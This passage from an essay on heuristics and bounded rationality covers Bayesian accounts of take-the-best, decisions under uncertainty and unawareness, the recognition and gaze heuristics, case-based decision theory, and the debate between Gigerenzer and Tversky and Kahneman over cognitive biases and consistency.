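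which is 24 per cent after 4 weeks, 49 per cent after 12 and 80 per cent after 50. Before noise, her expected error is 15.5, 6.2 and 1.8, lower each time than with either of the rules in the table. She never ignores the day of the week completely, but she gives it little weight until she has enough records.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of this kind of compromise. In the paper's first model, the learner knows which way each cue points and has a prior that the weights are close to zero. The stronger the prior, the less the data can move the weights. All the weights shrink, but the ratios between their sizes approach 1, and only their relative sizes affect which of two options has the higher total. An infinitely strong prior therefore gives tallying, and a very weak one gives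 something close to ordinary regression.

Their second model covers take-the-best. Its prior limits how much the learner adjusts for overlap between cues, but not her estimate of each cue's validity. She then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal. The model is ordinary regression with no prior and becomes take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong.

Parpart and colleagues ran both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every set. In the first model, ordinary regression beat tallying because the cue directions were given in advance. The less-is-more effect returned when the methods had to learn the directions from the data, so much of regression's error in small samples seems to come from getting cue directions wrong.

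This result explains how take-the-best can beat regression without contradicting Good. Regression has in effect no prior, so it is not an ideal Bayesian method. The result also counts against Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger statement that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" in such situations, even if thinking took no time or effort. They would gain from a well-chosen prior, but a person who meets a new problem has to find that prior, and the gain may be small. In Şimşek's 51 data sets, limiting the weights by an amount chosen through cross-validation raised regression's average accuracy by only about 1 per cent with numerical cues and half that with yes-or-no cues, though it helped much more in some sets.

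Bogdan (2026) proves in *Free Energy Heuristics* that an agent who is sufficiently unsure how reliable her evidence is should stop after a limited number of good cues, and that under a further condition she will make exactly the same choices as take-the-best. The agent in this proof weighs expected utility against a penalty for each cue that commits her to a firmer view of her own reliability, so Good's theorem, which assumes free information, does not apply. Bogdan tested the theory on language models, so it is not yet known whether it describes people.

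Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, object that Parpart and colleagues covered only a few basic heuristics and assumed that the possible states and outcomes are known. The proofs still hold, but these restrictions limit where they apply. Good's theorem also requires the possible states and outcomes to be known, because people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they have not thought of.

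## Choosing when facts, causes or outcomes are unknown

Good's theorem describes a person who can list everything that might happen and assign a probability to each possibility. Economists say a person faces risk if she knows the probabilities, and uncertainty if she can list the possibilities but does not know how likely they are. She is unaware if some possible outcomes have never occurred to her. If the stallholder at the summer fair has decades of weather records for the date, she faces something close to risk. Without records she faces uncertainty. If it has never crossed her mind that the organisers might cancel the fair, she is unaware.

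### Small worlds and the cautious rule

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had her own probabilities for all possible states, where a state is a description that settles everything relevant to her choice. He meant this theory for "small worlds", where she can look through all the consequences in advance. He thought it ridiculous to expect her to do this in larger problems, such as planning a picnic.

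One of Leonard Savage's small worlds is a decision about an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and can break the sixth straight in or test it in a separate dish. There are only two states, a fresh egg and a rotten one, and the result of each action in each state is easy to see. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a book by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, contrasts this with hiring a nanny. A candidate may turn out to be negligent, dishonest, untidy or quick to leave, and each state must specify which of these faults every candidate would have. With five candidates and four faults there are 2^20 states, over a million, and the parents may still have overlooked another fault.

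When a person can list the outcomes but not their probabilities, the cautious rule is max-min, which leads the stallholder to order sandwiches. This caution can be expensive. If the wholesaler took back unsold ice cream, so that ice cream paid 29 in the rain, she would still order sandwiches, giving up 60 in the sun to gain 1 in the rain.

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a milder version of the maximin rule for someone who can narrow the probabilities to a range. She works out each option's lowest expected utility within the range and chooses the option for which it is highest. If the chance of sun is between 0.5 and 0.7, the lowest expected utility is 30 for ice cream and 35 for sandwiches, so she orders sandwiches. If the chance is between 0.55 and 0.7, the figures are 37 and 35.5, so she orders ice cream. Neither version protects her against an outcome she has not listed.

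### Using a missing name as a clue

People's ignorance of things they have never come across can be informative. The recognition heuristic, the first step of take-the-best, relies on this when a person has heard of only one of two cities.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), calculated how well a person can expect to do on a test of every possible pair from N cities if she has heard of n of them.

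- In n(N − n) pairs she has heard of one city. She is right with probability α, the recognition validity, which is the share of such pairs in which the city she recognises is larger.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs she has heard of neither. She guesses and is right half the time.
- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs she has heard of both. She uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity.

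Adding up her correct answers and dividing by the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, gives

share correct = [α·n(N − n) + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β·n(n − 1)/2] / [N(N − 1)/2]

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them, the middle one of 50 and the eldest of all 100. For each sister, recognition validity (α) is .8 and knowledge validity (β) is .6.

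| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Share correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 3,160 | 190 | 60.1 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 780 | 1,770 | 68.1 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 190 | 3,160 | 66.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 60.0 |

The middle sister scores almost eight percentage points higher than the eldest, and somebody who recognised only 20 cities would do as well as the eldest. The last city a person learns shows why. Before she hears of it, she answers the 99 pairs that contain it by recognition and gets 80 per cent of them right. Afterwards she has to use her other knowledge on those pairs and gets 60 per cent right. Whenever recognition is more accurate than other knowledge (α > β), and neither accuracy changes as she learns, recognising every city is worse than recognising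 all but one.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the eldest sister has forgotten which 50 names she knew before she began revising. If she remembered, she could use that as her clue and get about 70 per cent right.

In reality α and β change as people learn. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore programmed a computer to learn the 83 German cities from the earlier contest in order of their fame among 67 Chicago students. Even when it also learned nine facts about each city, it did worse after learning all 83 than at 24 earlier stages.

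Recognition predicts size because large cities get into the news. Across the 83 cities, population correlated .70 with the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning the city, and the number of articles correlated .79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. The heuristic misleads when the press neglects a large city, as it did Essen and Dortmund.

### Whether people ignore what else they know

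In one experiment, 22 Chicago students judged which of two cities was larger. When they had heard of only one of the cities, they chose it 90 per cent of the time. Other things they knew may also have suggested that this city was larger, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 21 more students evidence against some familiar cities. They taught them that cities with a top-league football team are usually larger, and that these familiar cities had no team. The students still chose these cities over ones they had never heard of in 273 of 296 cases.

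This is weaker evidence than it looks. Going by what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, so the football evidence gave only about a .56 probability that it was the larger city. Someone who weighed this against a recognition validity near .8 would also have chosen the familiar city.

Evidence that people do better by knowing less is also modest. Fifty-two Chicago students scored 71.4 per cent on German cities and 71.1 per cent on American ones, a surprising tie. Sixteen Munich residents took tests on American cities over four weeks. As unfamiliar names became familiar, the residents' accuracy on the same questions fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent.

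Recognition can be a good predictor outside the laboratory. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) describes a study by two researchers who expected recognition to fail as a predictor at Wimbledon. The researchers asked German amateur tennis players which of the 2004 men's contestants they had heard of, and ranked the contestants by how many amateurs recognised them. This ranking correctly predicted 72 per cent of the winners, compared with 69 per cent for the tournament's seedings and 66 and 68 per cent for two official rankings.

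Critics have found that other knowledge also affects people's choices. Daniel Oppenheimer asked Stanford students to compare invented cities, such as Heingjing, with real ones they knew for reasons other than size, such as Chernobyl. The students judged the real city larger less than half the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that the heuristic applies only where people have reason to think recognition is correlated with size. Rüdiger Pohl's results are consistent with that reply. When people compared Swiss cities, their choices agreed with the heuristic 89 per cent of the time for population but only 54 per cent for distance from the centre of the country.

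Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Benjamin Hilbig and Pohl found that people chose the recognised city in 82 per cent of the pairs where it was larger and 76 per cent of those where it was smaller. If recognition alone decided the choice, the two rates should be about equal. Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth told Germans whether certain American cities had an international airport. Participants chose a recognised city over an unknown one 98 per cent of the time when told the recognised city had an airport, and 82 per cent when told it had none.

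When Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at individual participants in the airport study, they found that most had chosen the recognised city at least 97 per cent of the time, even when it had no airport, and that a minority had lowered the average. They also point out that the one study to test precise models in which people weigh recognition against other knowledge found none that predicted choices better than the plain heuristic. Many people do seem to ignore contrary facts, at least when recognition is a good guide, but others do not. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say they never claimed that everyone uses the rule, and they admit that little is known about what the others do.

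### Catching a ball without predicting its flight

People sometimes know what outcome they want but not what will cause it. Where a fly ball lands depends on its speed, launch angle and spin, and on the wind and air resistance, none of which a fielder can measure. In 1968 Seville Chapman suggested that the fielder does not need to know them if he watches how the ball rises in his view.

Suppose a ball comes straight towards the fielder at a constant horizontal speed v and lands after T seconds. With g for gravity and no air resistance, its height after t seconds is g·t(T − t)/2, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). If the fielder is standing on that point, the tangent of his angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance, or

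tangent = (g/2v) × t

which grows by the same amount every second. Anywhere else it speeds up or slows down. Here are the tangents for a ball that travels 80 metres in four seconds, with g rounded to 10:

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the landing point | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 m too far from the batter | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 m too near the batter | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

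*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes a rule for catching a fly ball. If the ball's rise in the fielder's view is slowing, it will land in front of him, so he runs forward. If the rise is speeding up, the ball will fly over him, so he runs back. If he keeps the rise steady, he and the ball arrive together.

The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes showed in 1996 that, to catch a ball, a fielder only has to keep his angle of gaze rising without letting it reach 90 degrees. This works despite air resistance, and he doesn't have to calculate tangents. The gaze heuristic is a simpler version for a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder fixes his eyes on the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant.

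In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (2006), McLeod, Reed and Dienes added a second rule for balls that go to one side, which controls how fast the fielder has to turn to keep the ball in view. They filmed five cricketers from above as each made 40 catches and worked out the angles every 40 milliseconds. In every catch the angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, as the theory predicts. The cricketers had plenty of time and could have learned where the balls would land, but they were still running when they made their catches, and were running as fast in their last twelve catches as in their first twelve. A simulated fielder that followed the two rules took paths indistinguishable from real fielders' paths.

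According to one rival theory, fielders run so that the ball's image travels in a straight line. This requires the vertical and horizontal angles to rise in constant proportion, but McLeod and colleagues found that they don't always do so. The theory also cannot explain how people catch a ball hit straight at them, since the horizontal angle is then always zero.

Another rival theory, reported in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball*, is that great fielders such as Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. William Warren and two colleagues tested all three theories in virtual reality by changing the ball's flight in mid-air, and the catchers responded as Chapman's strategy predicts. Warren concluded that this goes against popular models in which people carry the laws of physics in their heads (Brown University, 2010).

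Fielders may still predict, however. *The predictive outfielder* argues that people's movements lag behind what they see, so they need some forecast to make up for the delay. Fielders also have to decide whether a ball is worth chasing, and *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not base this judgement on Chapman's strategy. Fielders cannot always ignore spin either. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) describes balls hit almost straight up with so much spin that they can loop in the air, which misleads fielders who go by the angle and makes them run back and forth.

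The heuristics may also differ less from optimisation than they seem to. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model in which a catcher chooses the best movements given noisy vision and uncertain ball flight. If he has time to keep watching the ball, he runs much as the heuristics prescribe, although the model does not include them as rules.

### Judging options by similar cases

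The fielder at least knows that the ball will come down somewhere. The parents hiring a nanny can't list what might go wrong, but they can ask for references. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turned this habit into a formula. A case is a past problem, what someone did about it, and the result. An option's score is

score = Σ similarity × (result − aspiration level)

summed over the remembered cases in which someone chose that option. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a past problem resembles the present one. An option that nobody has tried scores 0.

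Suppose three nannies apply. Past employers have rated them out of 10, and the parents judge how similar each employer's household was to their own.

| Candidate | Ratings (similarity) | Score, aspiration 5 | Score, aspiration 6 | Score, aspiration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (.9), 7 (.5), 5 (.5) | 2.8 | 0.9 | −6.7 |
| Ben | 9 (.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cleo | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an aspiration level of 5, the parents hire Ana, because the formula adds up cases instead of averaging them, which favors a long, decent record. At 6, they hire Ben, who has one excellent reference. At 10, every candidate they know about falls short, so they hire Cleo, about whom they know nothing.

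The formula makes the parents satisficers in Simon's sense. If an option always gives the same result and that result is above their aspiration level, they keep choosing it and never try the others. For example, if three options always give 3, 5 and 8, someone who has an aspiration level of 0 and happens to start with the first will keep choosing it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved in *Case-Based Optimization* that a person who settles for any option that meets her aspirations can still learn to choose the best one if she adjusts those aspirations. She must move them towards the best average result she has had so far, and occasionally, but less and less often, raise them above it. She then tries every option and, in the long run, chooses the best one almost all the time, even if the payoffs are partly random. Both adjustments are necessary. The proof assumes that she faces the same problem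 over and over, so it doesn't cover choices that most people make only a few times, such as hiring a nanny.

Unlike the expected-utility rule, the case-based formula uses only outcomes that have actually occurred. Gilboa and Schmeidler regard the two theories as complementary. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines them in a model of a person who gives weight to both general theories and similar past cases.

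The case-based theory has some experimental support. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, applied it to a repeated game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate. The theory matched the rise and fall of cooperation in the group better than an existing statistical model did. However, this tested average behavior, and researchers using the theory have considerable freedom in deciding which cases count as similar.

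### Revising beliefs after a discovery

During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but had not considered that the first could lead to the second.

Ordinary Bayesian revision cannot handle the discovery of a new outcome. It works by ruling possibilities out, and an outcome that had no probability before can't acquire one afterwards. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) worked out a rule for adding possibilities. The chooser starts with a set of actions and a set of outcomes, and each state assigns an outcome to every action. Two actions and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9.

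Suppose a doctor is choosing between drugs A and B, each of which may or may not cure her patient. She then learns that either might damage his liver, and gives the new states a total probability of 0.2.

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs cure | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Only A cures | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Only B cures | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Neither cures | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The five states with liver damage | not considered | 0.20 |

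Every old probability falls by a fifth, so "both cure" remains four times as likely as "neither". Karni and Vierø derive this rule from the usual conditions for expected utility and two main additional assumptions. The first is that the discovery does not change how the doctor ranks gambles over the outcomes she already knew. The second is that it does not change her choice between two actions that differ only in the old states. If she discovers a third drug instead, each old state splits in two, according to whether the new drug would cure, and the ratios between the old states' probabilities again stay the same.

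The rule makes sense when a discovery gives no information about the old possibilities, but discoveries often do. If the doctor learns of liver damage because A harmed a patient much like hers, "only A cures" should lose more probability than "only B cures". Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states.

The theory provides no way to derive the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory provides no way to derive a person's first probabilities either. This is fair, but the doctor's choice may depend entirely on the 0.2. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and who attach a utility to the unknown, but these people must still decide for themselves how bad the unknown might be.

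Neither this theory nor the case-based one explains how a person thinks of a new outcome or where her list of options comes from. The case-based formula lets her choose without listing outcomes, but it scores every untried option zero, however bad its worst outcome could be. The parents who aspire to 10 would therefore hire Cleo whether the worst she could do was waste an afternoon or harm a child.

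## When heuristics mislead, and by what standard

Gigerenzer recalls that throughout the 1960s, psychologists who tested people's sense of probability mostly concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman overturned this view in the 1970s with short problems that most people, including many experts, got wrong. They too explained people's answers by heuristics, but learned about the heuristics mainly from the errors, much as researchers learn about eyesight from optical illusions.

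### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared judging a probability with judging a distance. Near objects usually look sharper than far ones, so people treat sharpness as a sign of nearness. This generally works, but it makes them overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge probabilities in a similar way, by answering an easier question in place of the hard one, and described three heuristics of this kind.

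Someone who uses representativeness judges how likely a thing is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. One problem describes Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail, and asks how likely he is to be a farmer, a librarian or to have one of several other occupations. People rank these by probability exactly as they rank them by resemblance, ignoring that there are far more farmers than librarians. Judging by resemblance also ignores sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students that 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and 15 in another, and asked which had more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The small hospital would average about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the share of boys tends to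 stray further from half in small samples.

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in that place.

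Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In the 1974 paper, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated that percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 when it had stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Some theorists think, however, that adjusting too little can be an efficient use of time.

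### A cab, a bank teller and a disease

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem about evidence, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85 per cent are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that in such conditions she identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at 80 per cent. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

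P(Blue, given that she says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 12/29

or about 41 per cent. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but she would also call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. People who answer 80 per cent have used her reliability and ignored the base rate, which is the share of each colour among the city's cabs.

Another problem concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman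 then changed the problem in several ways to make this rule easier to see.

| Version of the Linda problem | People | Broke the rule (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85 |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82 |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57 |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56 |
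| Rate them, as graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36 |

Subject expertise did not help. Doctors judged which symptoms were likely in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and in patients in similar cases. On average across these cases, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

In the third problem, from 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and students choose between two programmes. The first will save 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent of students chose the first. Other students read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that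 all 600 would. Of these students, 78 per cent chose the second. This is a framing effect, in which a change of description reverses a choice.

Framing and anchoring have replicated well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem and four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was about half its original size, and the anchoring effects were larger than in the original studies. The Linda effect depends more on conditions. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found that fewer people broke the conjunction rule when they were paid a little for a correct answer, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem in groups.

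### Gigerenzer's objections

Gigerenzer objects first to the explanation of these answers, though he does not dispute that people give them. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he complained that representativeness, availability and anchoring were still only labels after 25 years. Take-the-best predicts particular answers, but the three labels can cover opposite results. A researcher can attribute ignoring a base rate to representativeness and relying on it too heavily to anchoring.

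This criticism is only partly fair to representativeness, because researchers can measure resemblance separately. When Tversky and Kahneman had one group rank statements about Linda by resemblance and others rank them by probability, the average ranks correlated at .98. Resemblance therefore predicts the answers to a given problem, but not when people will stop relying on it, as many of the statistics students evidently did.

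Gigerenzer also objects that the problems often have more than one correct answer. In the cab problem, the figure of 41 per cent assumes that the witness would make errors at the same rate whatever the mix of cabs. Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness may take the mix into account. Suppose she knows that most cabs are Green, wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and can tell the colours apart as well as in the original problem. On the standard model of such judgements, she will say "Blue" for only about 42.5 per cent of Blue cabs and 3.1 per cent of Green ones. When she says "Blue", the chance that the cab was Blue is about 71 per cent. The usual answer of 80 per cent is then too high by about 9 percentage points, rather than 39.

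The wording of these problems is also ambiguous. "Probable" can mean plausible in ordinary English, and a reader who sees both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Gigerenzer estimates that between 20 and 50 per cent of people read it that way. This cannot be the whole explanation, since 57 per cent still broke the rule when the statement was that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist. In the disease problem, David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that framing had little effect once the wording ruled this out. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found the effect in 2016 after clarifying the wording.

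The most radical objection concerns single cases. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, points out that frequentists, the dominant school of statisticians, define probability as how often something happens in a long series. Linda is one woman, so on this view probability theory does not apply to her chance of being a bank teller, and no answer to the question can violate it.

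Choosing to bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller rather than a bank teller is a mistake if both bets pay the same, even if frequentists are right about the word "probability". The bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other one does. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. Among those who played for real money, 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the shorter sequence is part of the longer one and so appears whenever the longer one does.

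### Counting cases and drawing them at random

Gigerenzer's argument led to a useful prediction, that people would reason better about numbers of cases than about probabilities. Klaus Fiedler tested this in 1988 by asking how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Only 22 per cent gave the second group the higher number, compared with 91 per cent who made the same mistake when ranking probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983, using a question about health.

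Counting also helps people use base rates. Researchers told 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Asked for the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, almost half said 95 per cent, and only 18 per cent gave the Bayesian answer of 2 per cent. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in whole numbers. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51. With this wording, 76 per cent of Stanford students found the answer, compared with 12 per cent for the original. When students also marked the cases on a grid of 100 squares, 23 out of 25 succeeded. The new wording added some missing information, but further tests showed that most of the improvement came from the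 whole numbers, which save people a step because the counts already include the base rate.

Random sampling matters because a base rate is relevant only if the case comes from the group it describes. In another problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read short descriptions of men and judged whether each was an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse, yet the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Even for Dick, whose description fitted both professions equally well, both groups said 50 per cent. But the descriptions were invented, and people had only the experimenters' word that they had been drawn at random. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, their answers were closer to those given by Bayes's rule than to those that ignore the base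 rate. In repetitions of the original method, the difference between the two groups' answers about Dick ranged from 0 to 37 percentage points, compared with 40 if people had fully used the base rates. Base-rate neglect is therefore much less general than the early papers suggested.

### The joint experiments

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people also make systematic errors when they judge frequencies. They argued that someone who sees both questions about Linda can notice that one group includes the other, especially when the questions use whole numbers, so researchers should put each question to a different group to find out how people think without that hint. When Kahneman and Tversky did so, people who estimated "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average number than those who estimated "bank tellers".

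Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, suspected that people were reading "and" as combining two groups rather than as picking out their overlap. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. Hertwig asked students in Munich to estimate how many people out of 1,000 fit each of three descriptions. The averages were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

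Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig predicted that the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly mean two separate groups, would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports average estimates of how many of 100 people like Linda fit each phrase in the table. Each group of participants estimated one phrase, in some experiments along with unrelated categories, or fillers, such as high school teachers.

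| Phrase | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The results matched Kahneman's prediction with fillers and Hertwig's without them, which nobody had expected. Both agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, and that comparing makes the effect more likely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people override representativeness in some conditions. There was no effect for a second character, James, in the first experiment.

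Hertwig also warned against comparing different groups of people, since no individual in such a design contradicts himself. Birnbaum had shown how misleading these comparisons can be. One group rated how large the number 9 is, and another rated 221. The 9 got the higher average rating, presumably because people compared it with single digits and 221 with three-digit numbers.

In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda, with no sign that the ambiguity of "and" explained it, and again found no effect for James. Frequency questions therefore reduce the error mainly when the same person answers both questions.

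### Consistency, accuracy and success within limits

Experiments can determine how often people make these errors, which wordings and samples prevent them, and whether a named heuristic predicts the answers, but not whether someone who makes such an error is irrational, because the two schools apply different standards of rationality.

Tversky and Kahneman mostly judged heuristics by consistency, which requires a person's judgements and choices to fit together by the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer, in *Why Heuristics Work*, instead defines rationality by how well thinking succeeds in the world. Success can mean accuracy, as in the contest to judge the sizes of German cities, or doing well within a person's limits, which is closest to what Simon meant by bounded rationality.

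A person can do well by one standard, such as accuracy, and fail another, such as consistency. Suppose that 30 per cent of a doctor's feverish patients have flu. If she puts the chance of flu at 31 per cent and the chance of no flu at 70 per cent, she is inconsistent, because the figures add up to 101 per cent. Her colleague says 90 and 10, which is consistent but far less accurate. Consistency alone would not have helped the people who misjudged the cab either, since an answer of 80 per cent Blue and 20 per cent Green is inconsistent only if the person also accepts the other figures in the problem. When judgements are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the error may be trivial.

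### The money pump

The classic argument for consistency is that inconsistent people can lose money and get nothing in return. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes made this argument in 1955 about preferences that run in a circle. Simple heuristics can produce such circles, as when a flat-hunter takes the cheaper of two flats if the rents differ by at least 50, and otherwise takes the larger.

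| Flat | Monthly rent | Size (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 40 |
| B | 640 | 50 |
| C | 680 | 60 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the flat she prefers is larger. But she prefers A to C, because C costs 80 more. If she starts with A and an agent charges her 10 for each exchange, she will pay to move to B, then to C, then back to A. She then has the flat she started with and is 30 poorer, and the agent can repeat the cycle.

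A similar trap exists for probabilities. Suppose someone thinks $5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and $3 a fair price for one that pays $10 if she is a bank teller. A bookmaker sells him the first ticket and buys the second from him. He is now $2 down and cannot win it back, because whenever he collects $10 on the first ticket he has to pay $10 on the second. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, he pays $10 and collects nothing, for a total loss of $12.

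In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig asked whether people with inconsistent preferences suffer losses as a result. A money pump works only if a trader knows the victim's preferences and the victim keeps paying without noticing. In a large literature, the three researchers found little evidence that people who break the rules of consistency end up poorer, less healthy or less happy, and they concluded that consistency is not a general standard of rationality.

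There can also be good reasons for circular choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may change their minds between choices, which does not make them inconsistent at any one moment. An animal may also use its present options to predict what food will be available soon, and choosing in a circle may then get it the most food over time.

Their review is good evidence against treating every inconsistency as harmful, but weaker evidence that inconsistency is harmless, because few researchers had looked for harm and small losses spread over a lifetime would be hard to detect. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported in 2007 that people who did better on a set of decision tasks, some of which tested consistency, also reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives. This is only a correlation, and the tasks also measured other skills. The practical risk of inconsistency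 depends on how often a person meets someone who can exploit it, which is rare for a flat-hunter but happens every day to a bookmaker with inconsistent odds.

### Whether standards should bend to human limits

No one can keep all their beliefs consistent. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered checking 138 logically independent beliefs for contradictions by listing every combination of true and false. There are 2^138 combinations, about 3 × 10^41, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need about 10^16 years. Many philosophers hold that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. If so, no one can be obliged to be completely consistent, and falling short of that is not irrational.

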